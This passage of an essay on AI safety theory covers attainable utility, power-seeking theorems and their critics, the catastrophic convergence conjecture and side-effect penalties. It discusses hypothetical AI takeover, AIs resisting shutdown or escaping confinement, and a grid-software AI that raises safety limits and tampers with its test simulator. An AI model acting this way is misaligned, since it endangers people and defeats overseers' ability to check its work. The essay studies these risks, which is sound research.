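G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) offers a cleaner test, which Lamb considers a striking forerunner of the last man. Moore imagined one world as beautiful as possible and another that was simply a heap of filth, and supposed that no human being could ever see either. He still thought it rational to produce the beautiful one. If we also assume that no other creature could live in either world, the two don't differ in what anyone can do, so lost options can't explain his preference. Even in 1903, though, Moore considered the value of unseen beauty negligible next to the value of someone's awareness of it.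 By 1912 he had given up this view and thought that nothing could be good in itself unless it involved some feeling and some other form of consciousness.

Routley briefly considered a repair to the principle that resembles Turner's fish tank. It would also require people to avoid acts that would harm others "were they placed in the environment". He called this "none too adequate" and suggested that it might be better to scrap the principle. One difficulty is that the clause would rule out far too many acts, including acceptable ones such as demolishing an empty building, which would harm anyone placed inside.

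Other philosophers resisted Routley's conclusion. John Passmore, in a 1974 book that Lamb quotes, openly treated human interests as paramount. He argued that traditional morality is enough to condemn pollution and the destruction of species, because these injure our fellow human beings, present and future. On that reasoning, ruining a forest that later generations need is wrong, but the last man injures nobody. Lynch and Wells argue that non-human things have aesthetic but not moral value, which would make the last man a vandal but not a wrongdoer. Our reaction to him may also be a habit, because in every real case we have come across, someone who destroyed a forest for no reason was harming somebody or showing a bad character, and it is hard to set this aside when we imagine the last man.

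In *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, Routley and Routley answer the charge that values must come down to somebody's interests by pointing out that people often value things that bring them no advantage, such as a wilderness they work to save but never expect to visit. They also deny that valuing something for its own sake means treating its value as independent of all valuing experience. Their view thus allows someone to value a place without being there.

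Attainable utility can represent this attitude. Suppose an agent at the hub has a goal that gives 1 for every step on which A remains intact, wherever the agent is. Its attainable utility is 10, and drops to 0 if something destroys A, even though the agent never meant to go there. But the victim is now a present agent with a particular goal, and the event is a value-specific catastrophe for that agent. In the last man's world, nobody with such a goal survives, unless the man himself has it. If he does wrong, Turner's definition doesn't capture why.

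### Weighting by the chance of arrival

The fish tank example is also hard to reconcile with Turner's claims that objective impact is local and that unreachable stars don't matter to us. If an empty tank can lose an ability, so can an empty solar system. Jumbling the stars might ruin thousands of planets where some creature could have lived. If we read the footnote as a claim about what matters, this would be one of the largest losses imaginable.

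We can reduce the conflict by separating the size of a loss from the weight we give it. Turner doesn't propose a way to do this, but an obvious one is to multiply the loss by the chance that someone will be there to bear it. Suppose a rockfall permanently closes A, so an agent at the hub with goal A would lose 9 units of attainable utility. The expected loss is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 if there is a 0.2 chance that such an agent will ever come, and 0 if there is no chance.

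By this method, the unreachable stars don't count for visitors from Earth, but they would still count for any aliens who live among them or might evolve there. This is consistent with Turner, who claimed only that the stars don't matter to us.

The expected losses of different visitors add up. If ten agents with goal A each have a 0.2 chance of coming to the hub, the expected loss is 18, twice what a single agent standing there would lose. So it can be worse to ruin an empty place that many agents might use than an occupied one that only its occupant will use.

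To measure the loss, we should follow the agents who might have come to the hub, wherever they end up. If a traveller could have attained 9 at the hub and goes somewhere else to attain 7, the rockfall has caused a loss of 2. We shouldn't use the chance of arrival after the rockfall, because news of it might keep away everyone with goal A. The loss would then appear to be 0, however severe the damage.

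The definition of attainable utility gives no reason to discount these losses for delay. The discount factor applies to an agent's own later rewards, not to losses that other agents suffer later. If it were applied to those losses at 0.9 per step, a loss of 9 to an agent who arrives in fifty steps would count for only about 0.05, and the losses of nearly all absent agents would be negligible.

If we weight losses by the chance that an agent will arrive, we can keep the point in Turner's footnote that a loss can matter when no agent is present. But there has to be some chance that one will arrive. Being able to imagine a fish in the tank isn't enough, though the footnote might suggest that it is. The loss of either of Moore's two worlds therefore gets no weight, and neither does the loss of the last man's trees once the animals have gone. Anyone who still thinks it is wrong to destroy them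 needs a reason other than lost abilities.

For most places within our reach, we can't be sure that no one will want them. If we don't know whether anyone will want a place, we have a reason to wait before ruining it, because keeping options open is valuable.

### Mars and the icy moons

Nobody lives on Mars, but spacecraft engineers take precautions for the sake of people who may study it later. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to avoid the harmful contamination of other worlds. To help them comply, the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, maintains a voluntary policy on planetary protection. The current version's two objectives are to keep missions from compromising the scientific study of how life began and evolved, and to keep material brought back from space from endangering the Earth (COSPAR, 2026). The policy is therefore mainly for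 future scientists and people on Earth. It doesn't list the welfare of any Martian organisms as a separate aim.

Coustenis, Hedman and Doran (2023), who lead COSPAR's planetary protection panel, want to prevent a case in which rovers searching Martian soil for evidence of past life find bacteria that travelled there from Earth. If such bacteria spread, nobody could collect them all, and everyone who later found a microbe on Mars would have to ask where it came from. Scientists would lose some of their ability to find out whether Mars ever had life of its own, even though the planet would look the same and the rovers would work as well as before.

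COSPAR generally limits the chance of contamination to 1 in 1,000 during a fixed *period of biological exploration*. For Mars, the period is 50 years from each spacecraft's launch. For icy worlds such as Europa and Enceladus, which have oceans under their ice, it is 1,000 years from the start of this century, and the limit is 1 in 10,000. A Mars orbiter can comply by having at most a 1 percent chance of hitting the planet in its first 20 years and at most a 5 percent chance in the next 30. A Mars lander may carry up to 500,000 bacterial spores, but if it is looking for living organisms, it may have no more than 30 on its surfaces, or on the parts that handle samples.

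The fixed 1,000-year period works like a rough forecast of when people will explore a world. Scientists planning a mission to Ganymede, a moon of Jupiter, calculated that debris from a crash would take at least 7,000 years to reach ice warm enough for microbes from Earth to multiply. This is well beyond the period, which helped justify placing the mission in a less strict category. A scientist who explores Ganymede in the year 10,000 therefore gets no weight, even though the damage might be permanent by then. COSPAR justifies the period as protecting the *initial* exploration of each world. This is sensible if the first thorough search settles whether there is life, but the period could prove too short if that search takes longer than expected.

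The policy also depends on what the visitors will want. COSPAR asks for no biological controls on missions to Io, another moon of Jupiter, because Io is of no direct interest for understanding the origin of life. Contaminating Mars would frustrate astrobiologists but make little difference to someone who wanted to mine the planet or live there. The contamination would be closer to a value-specific catastrophe than an objective one, though nearly all the victims would be absent when it happened.

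The first people to reach Mars could take away an option from those who arrive later if they contaminate the planet. COSPAR accepts that a crew on the surface can't do everything in closed systems, but insists that the goals of planetary protection should not be relaxed for human missions. *Planetary Protection Knowledge Gap Closure Enabling Crewed Missions to Mars* (Spry, 2024) reports evidence that a crewed mission could comply if researchers establish how contamination survives and travels, and space agencies and companies agree on how to judge the risk.

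### Orbits full of debris

Many kinds of agent could use an empty orbit, but debris can make it dangerous before any of them arrive. Fragments of old satellites circle the Earth at several kilometres per second, fast enough for a small one to wreck a spacecraft. In 2009, a working American communications satellite collided with a dead Russian one at an altitude of nearly 800 km, leaving about 2,000 pieces large enough to track.

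The thin upper atmosphere usually drags such debris down within several years if it is below about 600 km. At 800 km this can take centuries, and above 1,000 km it can take a thousand years or more. A collision at a low altitude therefore mainly affects current operators, while most of the people harmed by one at a high altitude may not have been born yet. In 1978 two NASA scientists, Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais, warned that once there are enough objects in a band of orbits, collisions could create fragments faster than the atmosphere removes them, even if nobody launches anything else.

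Someone will almost certainly want to use the most useful orbits, so there is little reason to count their loss for less because users might never arrive. People also use satellites for many different goals, such as forecasting the weather, navigating, communicating and spying on one another. Losing access to an orbit is therefore closer to an objective loss than contaminating Mars is.

However, operators can often use another altitude, so they lose only the difference between the closed orbit and the next best one. Suppose a future operator could attain 9 with a satellite in one band of orbits, 8 in a second and nothing anywhere else. The operator loses 1 if debris closes the better band, and the remaining 8 if debris later closes the second band too.

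## Destroying options and taking control of them

Debris makes an orbit dangerous for every operator. If one operator instead kept an orbit clear but threatened to shoot down anyone else's satellites, the orbit would remain as useful as before, but only to that operator.

In Turner's example of this kind of loss, you build a settlement, and he catches you off guard, takes it over, fortifies it and hires people to keep you out. Now he can farm the land and use the trade goods there, and you can't. He could leave and let you have it all back, but he points out that being able to give you what you want doesn't mean he will. Pollution has ruined the nearby river, so neither of you can drink from it. The ruined river is a case of destruction, which removes an option for everyone, while the takeover is a case of *capture*, in which one agent takes control of options that others had.

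Suppose 100 agents stand at the hub of the four-place world. If rockfalls close all four outer places, each agent's POWER (its average ability to achieve goals) falls from 1 to 0. If one agent instead locks the four places and keeps the only key, its POWER stays at 1, but the other 99 agents' POWER falls to 0, the same loss they would suffer from the rockfalls.

The keyholder can open the locks at any time. But if nothing the others do will ever change its mind, their loss is as irreversible as if a rockfall had caused it.

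An agent that takes control of options can also end up destroying them. Suppose the keyholder has goal A and dismantles B, C and D to fortify A. It can still attain 9 for goal A, but its POWER falls to 0.25 because nobody can achieve the other three goals. In a footnote to *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, Turner compares an AI that turns the universe into a paperclip factory to a statistical model that overfits its data. The AI fits the world so closely to one goal that the world no longer suits any other. Even if the AI changed its mind, it might not be able to restore what it took from people.

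Turner also quotes Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who drew a similar distinction when she considered the far future. She thought that humanity's share of the universe would depend mainly on whether any agent could still colonise space and on how humans and AI systems divided power. A severe enough nuclear winter would affect the first, and an AI takeover would affect the second.

### Is a takeover an objective catastrophe?

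If an AI took control of the world, billions of people would lose their ability to get what they want, whatever their goals, and the AI would become more able to get what it wants. This seems to be an objective catastrophe by Turner's wording, since it would happen to "a lot of agents".

Other ways of measuring the loss give a different answer. When one agent locks the four places, average POWER falls from 1 to 0.01, but the best-placed agent still has a POWER of 1, so a measure of what at least one agent can still do would show no loss. If the AI took control only from humans, the answer would depend on the threshold for "a lot of agents", as it did for the trauma.

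A commenter on *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* worried that a powerful agent pursuing some goal while avoiding objective catastrophes would still have a reason to dethrone humans, and so to cause the worst thing for humans that isn't an objective catastrophe. Turner replied that he considered objective catastrophe just a useful concept, and wasn't thinking of having an agent optimise for "not an objective catastrophe".

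This answers the objection but limits how the definition can be used. People can sort disasters using a term with a vague threshold because they can argue about borderline cases, but a capable agent that only has to stay on the right side of the threshold could exploit those cases.

Another commenter suspected that "catastrophe" here really meant taking control away from humans, which would happen even if a friendly AI took over. Turner disagreed, because a powerful agent that helps you get what you want doesn't destroy your ability to get it. For example, if the keyholder opens any door on request and each request takes one step, the other agents can attain 8.1 for every goal instead of 9, and their POWER is 0.9. They keep most of their ability even though they no longer control the doors. These figures assume that the keyholder will always be helpful, and people in this position would have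 good reason to worry that it might stop helping.

### Ogre and Giant

An AI can want what people have without disliking them. Turner imagines two agents, Ogre and Giant, that are each rewarded for gaining power. Their reward functions are identical, but that doesn't mean they will cooperate. For example, two agents that are each rewarded for drinking coffee will compete for it, because each wants to drink it itself.

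Ogre's power depends on resources, because most goals require them. Giant will keep resources from Ogre to protect its own power, so Ogre can gain power by dethroning Giant. As Turner says, they can't both be king. To be aligned, two agents must want the same kind of future, which isn't the same as having matching reward functions.

Most agents don't seek power for its own sake, but Turner thinks the argument usually applies to them too because they need the same resources. A machine that maximises paperclips and one that maximises staples obstruct each other without any hostility. He explains the standard stories about dangerous AI similarly. An AI that escapes from its confinement or refuses to be shut down is trying to become better able to achieve its goal, and people are an obstacle to that.

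This depends on what the agents share. In the ordinary four-place world, an agent with goal A and an agent with goal B leave the hub for different places, and each attains 9. Now suppose the outer places are locked and there is only one key. If the first agent keeps the key, the second attains 0. If the first agent enters A and throws the key back, the second starts one step late and attains 8.1. The agents have little to fight over as long as the first can finish with the key. But an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible never finishes with its steel, so other agents can't use it.

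Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes a case without competition. A group of friends ordering a pizza all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they would accept any other toppings that one of them suggested. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves open how often an agent pursuing power must disempower others.

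*Constant-sum* games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, are at the other extreme. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a 2021 project by Stavrianos under Turner's supervision, defines a player's POWER as the most reward that the player could expect, averaged over the player's possible goals, if everyone else kept to their current strategies. It proves that the players' POWER in a constant-sum game adds up to at least the fixed total. The sum equals that total only in a *Nash equilibrium*, where every player is already doing as well as possible given what the others do.

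Suppose Ogre hides the only key in one of two boxes and Giant may open one of them. Whoever ends up with the key gets 9, and the other gets 0. If Ogre always uses the left box and Giant always opens the right one, Ogre gets 9 by carrying on and Giant could get 9 by switching boxes, so their POWER adds up to 18. If Giant starts choosing at random, Ogre can expect only 4.5 while Giant could still get 9 by switching to the left box, so the sum is 13.5. If both choose at random, each can expect 4.5 and the sum is 9. A chess game between two beginners is like the first case, because either player could win easily by playing perfectly, so both have the power to win.

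Improving your own strategy therefore doesn't raise your POWER, but it lowers your opponents', because they can no longer take advantage of your mistakes. Turner had expected the sum to be constant and didn't believe the theorem at first. A commenter thought it was pretty obvious that better play by one side leaves less for the other, but became more interested after realising why the sum could exceed the total.

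The theorem fits Turner's view that agents fight over resources only once they are sufficiently advanced. It doesn't establish that view, because in a constant-sum game one player's gain is another's loss by definition. Turner's intuition was that "after some point" one agent's gain is also another's loss when their goals merely differ. Stavrianos called the constant-sum game one limiting case. He suspected that the other was a game in which all players have identical rewards and everyone's POWER is as high as it can be. Humans and AI systems would usually fall in between, where the theorem doesn't apply.

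### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner's *catastrophic convergence conjecture* connects this competition with catastrophe: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." He counts a goal as aligned if its optimal policies do what we want, considering only policies that remain optimal as the agent cares more about the future. He is concerned with how an agent's behaviour affects people, whatever the agent intends. The conjecture applies to agents in the real world or somewhere similarly complex, so a perfect tic-tac-toe player isn't a counterexample. It also covers only a single capable AI, not the wider effects of many people deploying such systems.

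In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, Turner derives it from two claims:

- If humans still have control over the future, their long-term prospects are still reasonably good.
- Realistically, agents have a reason to take control from humans only to gain power for their own goals.

The first claim implies that an AI that ruins our prospects must have taken control from us, and the second that it did so to gain power. Turner was fairly sure of the second claim. The first is hard to assess because it depends on what "control over the future" means. After a nuclear war, the survivors might be free of any other agent's control and still have terrible prospects. If we reply that they no longer control the future because they can't achieve much, the first claim is nearly true by definition.

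Turner allows several exceptions. An agent whose best policy is to do nothing may have an unaligned goal, but it causes no catastrophe. (One commenter noted that giving such a goal to a system that protects the Earth from asteroids could be catastrophic.) An "evil" agent that values harming us would cause a catastrophe, but power would only be a means of doing what it already wanted to do. And an AI that mismanaged a power grid could set off a nuclear war. Turner doesn't count this against the conjecture, which is about why catastrophic policies are *optimal* for an agent.

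Another commenter worried that readers would infer more from Turner's wording than it supports. People teleported to the moon tend to die because of a lack of oxygen, but it doesn't follow that they would tend to survive if they had oxygen. Similarly, even if unaligned goals tend to lead to catastrophe because of power-seeking, removing the incentive to seek power might not prevent it. This matters because Turner wanted to make agents safe by penalising them for gaining power, which works only if few catastrophes have other causes.

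At the end of his series, Turner put the probability that the conjecture is true at 70 percent. If it is true, he gave an 85 percent probability that his idealised penalty would prevent catastrophe, which makes the chance that both hold about 60 percent. In a footnote to the first figure, he writes that there seems to be a dichotomy between catastrophes that a goal favours directly and those it favours through power-seeking, but that Victoria Krakovna, another AI safety researcher, has intuitions in the other direction.

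Turner later added a broader warning to these posts, which treat a reward function as specifying an agent's goal. He now considers this a misconception that can seriously damage people's understanding of how AI works. When developers train a system, he says, rewards strengthen or weaken whatever computations produced its behaviour. The system may never pursue reward, or whatever the reward was supposed to represent. So even if the conjecture is true of optimal policies, we could learn little from it about the systems that developers train.

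### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* provides the mathematical support for the conjecture. In one of its examples, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or be shut down. It can move around inside either room but can't leave, and shutdown is permanent. Turner and colleagues again reshuffle the rewards among the states, this time to find which first move is best. For most reshufflings, the highest reward is somewhere other than shutdown, so the agent does better by entering a room.

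More generally, suppose two moves lead to separate parts of the world, and the first part contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the second. Then the first move is optimal for at least as many reshufflings as the second. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents would generally prevent people from deactivating them if they could. They conjecture, but don't prove, that patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

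The theorems apply only to optimal policies for agents that can observe the full state of the world. Turner acknowledges in another footnote that this is unrealistic, but he finds the results informative and thinks there are strong intuitive arguments for the same conclusion.

A more basic objection, from the philosopher David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), is that something can be useful for many goals without many agents pursuing it, and that agents can pursue it without going to extremes. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To predict a catastrophe, we need to show that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

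Thorstad argues that the theorems don't show that an AI would try to disempower humanity. If an AI is already trying to do so, it matters whether it would resist being shut down, but neither resistance to shutdown nor a preference for keeping options open shows that it would try. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that an agent could lose options by disempowering humans because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

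In his second challenge, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so the theorem implies that entering Dreamland tends to be optimal. We could then make power-seeking agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If we reply that a sensible agent would see these states as much the same, we give up the assumption that every state is equally likely to have a high reward, which is the assumption that made shutdown look unattractive.

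Subdividing D can also shrink the loss of POWER in the four-place world. If we again divide D into 100 cells, let the agent go straight to any of them from the hub, and draw a separate random reward between 0 and 1 for every state, POWER is 104/105 at the hub and 100/101 in D. An agent that enters D then loses almost no POWER. With the original four goals, which treat all the cells alike, POWER still falls from 1 to 0.25. Whether entering D is a disaster depends on which goals we consider realistic, and we can't learn that by counting states.

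Lastly, Thorstad doubts that reshuffled goals tell us much about an agent's behaviour, since an agent pursues the goal it has. He values helping an old lady across the street and strongly disvalues robbing her. Swapping the two values gives someone who would rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more reshufflings that favour crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime.

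This seems right as a criticism of counting reshufflings, but it leaves open how close training brings an AI's goals to the ones its designers wanted. Thorstad (2024) says in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the theorems assume almost nothing about the designers, so we learn at most that designers should exercise some judgment. He also thinks the theorems treat agents as wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to understand why they shouldn't.

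In the 2026 paper, Thorstad supports this by asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it is a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asks whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refuses and gives sensible moral reasons. This shows that a model can recognise a bad plan when someone describes it, but it is weaker evidence about what an agent would do if it came across such a plan while pursuing a goal. Thorstad also argues that recognising that something is useful doesn't settle whether an agent will pursue it.

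### When the agent's goals are unknown

Tarsney tries to identify what is true in the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. He considers an agent choosing between branches of a decision tree. Each branch gives it access to a set of *lotteries*, or probabilities of ending up with various outcomes. We know almost nothing about how much the agent values each outcome, except that it doesn't value them all equally. If one branch offers every lottery the other does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it than the other. If it improves on the other branch in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will give something up or take a risk to get there.

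However, real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of branches and still predict which one such an agent is more likely to choose. We can adapt his proof to the four places. Suppose the first branch lets the agent rule out any one place, after which it ends up in one of the other three with equal probability. The second branch lets it pick a favourite, where it ends up with probability 1/2, and it ends up in each of the others with probability 1/6.

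| The agent's values | Rule out one place | Pick a favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Happy anywhere except one place (easy to please) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Happy in only one place (hard to please) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent prefers the first branch, and the hard-to-please agent prefers the second. Unless we know which kind of agent it is, we can't say which branch gives it more power in any sense that predicts its choice.

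Tarsney concludes that the idea of convergence on power contains some truth but might not predict much. It predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it liked. Most agents would be tempted by such power unless they had to give up a great deal to get it or expected to do very well anyway. We can infer little about a world with many powerful agents, where nobody can hope for that much control and seeking power is risky. Turner's conjecture is therefore better supported for an AI that could take over the world than for one that could only gain a modest advantage. Tarsney doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random goals, and thinks it is unclear whether aligning them will be hard.

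### Catastrophe through competence

The argument that unaligned goals lead to catastrophe can also be made without mentioning power. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), who also devised the Minecraft argument, compare two ways an agent can act in ignorance. A robot with a randomly chosen policy will probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward function is much more dangerous because it is competent and will do everything it can to bring about whatever that function favours, which may look nothing like the world we know.

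They call the best expected result of the first kind the *contemporary value*, V₀, and the best of the second kind the *primordial value*, V̄. Both are measured by the designer's true preferences. As with the baseline and orthogonal values, a result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold, V†, between V₀ and V̄.

The agent maximises only an approximation of those preferences, called a *proxy*. Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that the proxy must contain about the true preferences if the agent is to avoid catastrophe:

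information ≥ (1/p) × d(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here p is the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. The number σ̄ measures how much results vary around V̄. The function d, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two probabilities are. It grows as V̄ + σ̄/2 approaches zero, which roughly means that acceptable outcomes become harder to find.

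The factor 1/p is there because the agent has to know more than one good outcome before it can expect to find one that it can bring about. If each outcome has only a one in a million chance of being attainable, the agent needs a list of about a million.

The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, and never updates it.
- The proxy judges outcomes only, whatever the agent did to bring them about.
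- The agent knows its environment and finds the policy that is best by the proxy.
- The true reward of each outcome is an independent draw from the same distribution, so learning that one outcome is good tells the agent nothing about any other.
- The true rewards are independent of which outcomes are attainable.

The fourth assumption is unrealistic, since people who like one city will probably like it with one more tree. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version in which outcomes form groups with equal rewards. They argue that this grouping wouldn't help much if similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But at least one outcome in a broad group, such as every outcome in which the city survives, would usually be attainable, so 1/p for that group is close to 1.

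The last assumption is also doubtful. Turner cites earlier work by Rohin Shah and others on inferring what people want from the state of the world. If you wake up surrounded by vases, vases are probably important to someone. People have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves, so what is attainable from its current state is probably related to what they like.

The size of the bound also depends heavily on V̄ and σ̄. Suppose V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, and p is one in a million. Then d is about 4 bits, and the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. A designer could easily supply that. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that a safe proxy might need millions or billions of such outcomes. For d to reach one terabyte, V̄ + σ̄/2 would have to be smaller than 1/2^(16 trillion). Even a slight preference among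 worthless outcomes could make σ̄ far larger than that threshold. The theorem gives only a minimum, so a safe proxy might still need much more information.

One way to avoid this result is to limit the agent's competence. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can produce results better than V₀ if the agent stays close enough to a harmless default policy. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Another way is to keep updating the proxy as the designer sees what the agent does, which the theorem doesn't cover. They also leave open whether the theorem applies to systems that developers train and then freeze, since such a system may not be maximising anything once it is in use.

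One of their examples is an AI that writes software for a power grid. The company rewards it for keeping outages rare and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading exceeds a limit, so the AI raises the limits. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The grid then has fewer outages but a higher risk of a catastrophic blackout.

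Turner mentioned a mismanaged power grid as a catastrophe not caused by power-seeking. Here, though, the dangerous policy is optimal for the AI's own objective. This fits the part of his conjecture that says unaligned goals tend to have catastrophic optimal policies, but not his explanation that power-seeking is the reason. The AI reduces the company's ability to notice the problem by tampering with the simulator, but it doesn't need to take control of the grid from anyone. A penalty on gaining power might therefore not stop it from raising the limits.

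## Impact measures that penalise lost options

To penalise an agent for removing options, designers need a formula that the agent can work out at every step. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave such penalties a general form. At each step the agent receives

r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the agent's task, s is the current state of the world, and s′ is a *baseline* state, meant to represent how the world would be without the agent's influence. The function d measures how far s deviates from s′, and the number β sets how much that deviation matters compared with the task.

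Suppose one agent's fastest way across a room would break a vase, and another agent has to break eggs to make an omelette. A modest penalty for breaking things is enough to save the vase, because walking around it takes only a moment. The second agent will still make the omelette, because it is worth more than the penalty for a few eggs. A strict rule against irreversible actions would also save the vase, but it would forbid the omelette.

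Designers must therefore choose a baseline and a way to measure deviation from it, and a bad choice of either can make the agent behave strangely.

### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state, but the world also changes without the agent. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, who eats it. Nobody can undo this, so an agent that compares the world with its starting state is penalised when the customer eats. It can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour *interference*.

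The same thing can happen in the four-place world. Suppose builders are about to fence off A permanently, and the penalty is the share of the five places that the agent can no longer reach. Once the fence is up, the agent receives a penalty of 0.2 at every step, even though it didn't build the fence, so it has a reason to stop the builders.

We can remove this reason by comparing the world with how it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi and the builders would have put up the fence anyway, so neither event costs the agent anything. (The baseline value that Marklund and colleagues use is similar, but it measures performance instead of impact.)

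This *inaction* baseline causes problems when the agent's job is to prevent something. In another test world, a vase will break when it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent gets a reward for lifting it off. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent can keep being penalised for the difference as long as the vase is intact. It then does best by collecting its reward and putting the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

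In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues proposed the *stepwise inaction* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for one step only. Once the agent has rescued the vase, doing nothing leaves it intact, so the agent incurs no further penalty and has no reason to put the vase back.

However, a comparison over one step misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact a step later, and by the time it lands, doing nothing wouldn't save it. The agent therefore has to simulate what would happen if it acted and then did nothing for a while, and compare that with doing nothing from the start.

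*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where even this version fails. An agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation predicts the broken vase, so the agent is penalised for opening the door. But once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent gets the same penalty whether or not it closes the door and has no reason to do so. The older inaction baseline compares the outcome with one where the vase is intact, which gives the agent a reason to close the door.

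Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo an effect of the agent's action. Krakovna and colleagues argue that undoing an effect is bad only if the effect was part of the task. They recommend returning to the baseline of inaction from the start. They also recommend rewarding the agent for every step on which the vase is intact, instead of for lifting it off the belt, so that it loses reward if it puts the vase back. Designers then have to describe the task well, but they don't have to list everything that could go wrong.

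Doing nothing can also be reckless. If the driver of a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. An agent with the stepwise baseline is therefore not penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it is hard to define such a baseline for every task.

Turner and colleagues interpret each baseline as an assumption about what makes the world suitable for the designers' real goal. The starting state is the right comparison if the world was already suitable. Inaction from the start is right if processes already under way will make it suitable, and stepwise inaction is right if people and other processes keep adjusting to what the agent does. A factory with workers in it fits the last description best, but few places fit only one of the three descriptions.

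### Relative reachability

The other choice is how to measure deviation. Earlier researchers measured it by how hard it is to return to the baseline state. This penalises all irreversible changes equally, so an agent that has to break an egg gets no further penalty for setting fire to the kitchen.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a box that blocks an agent's way. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it will be stuck forever, or take a slightly longer route and push it to one side. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting arrangement, because even if it can push the box back, it ends up on the wrong side of the box. Both routes therefore get the same penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one.

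*Relative reachability* looks at every state the agent could have reached, instead of the baseline state alone. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. It is the expected value of γᴺ under the best policy for getting there, where N is the number of steps this takes. Without discounting, R is simply the probability of ever getting there. The penalty is the average reduction over all states:

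d(s; s′) = (1 / number of states) × the sum over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The maximum with 0 means that a state counts only if it has become harder to reach. Gains elsewhere can't cancel the loss.

In the four-place world, suppose the agent is at the hub and the baseline is to stay there. Without discounting, the penalty for entering A is 0, because the agent can reach all five places from either the hub or A. The penalty for entering D is 0.8, because from D the agent can no longer reach the other four of the five places. At γ = 0.9, the penalty for entering A is 0.074, because most places are now a step further away, and the penalty for entering D is 0.74.

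Krakovna and colleagues also considered penalising lost empowerment, which measures how much influence an agent has. If an agent replaced the sushi on the belt with the vase, its empowerment could stay the same even though the vase was lost, but the relative reachability penalty would count that loss.

They trained simple learning agents with every combination of baseline and deviation measure. When the baseline was the starting state, relative reachability made agents take the sushi off the belt. When the baseline was inaction from the start, most versions of the penalty made agents put the vase back on the belt. Undiscounted relative reachability did not, because taking the vase off removes no options and so incurs no penalty. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability avoided both faults and also kept agents from pushing the box into the corner.

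To get these results, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on a measure of true performance that the agent couldn't see. Real designers wouldn't have such a measure. Relative reachability also gives every state the same weight, so it has the same problem as counting options. If we divide D into a hundred cells, the penalty for entering it is less than 0.04. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from people. They also note that calculating the reachability of every state from every other is feasible only in very small worlds.

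### Attainable utility preservation

*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, measures deviation by how well the agent could pursue various goals. The designers supply a set of *auxiliary goals*, which need not include the goal they really want. The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × [sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|] / [sum over i of Qᵢ(s, ∅)]

R is the goal the designers gave the agent, and ∅ is doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent can attain for auxiliary goal i if it takes action a in state s. λ sets the strength of the penalty. The denominator, or scale, is there because rewards have no natural unit. This choice of denominator assumes that the auxiliary rewards are positive, but designers can instead divide by the penalty for some mild action.

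We can use the four goals of the four-place world as auxiliary goals, with γ = 0.9. For an agent at the hub, doing nothing means staying there for one step, which leaves an attainable value of 8.1 for each goal. The scale is therefore 4 × 8.1 = 32.4.

| Action at the hub | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C | Goal D | Summed change | Divided by the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
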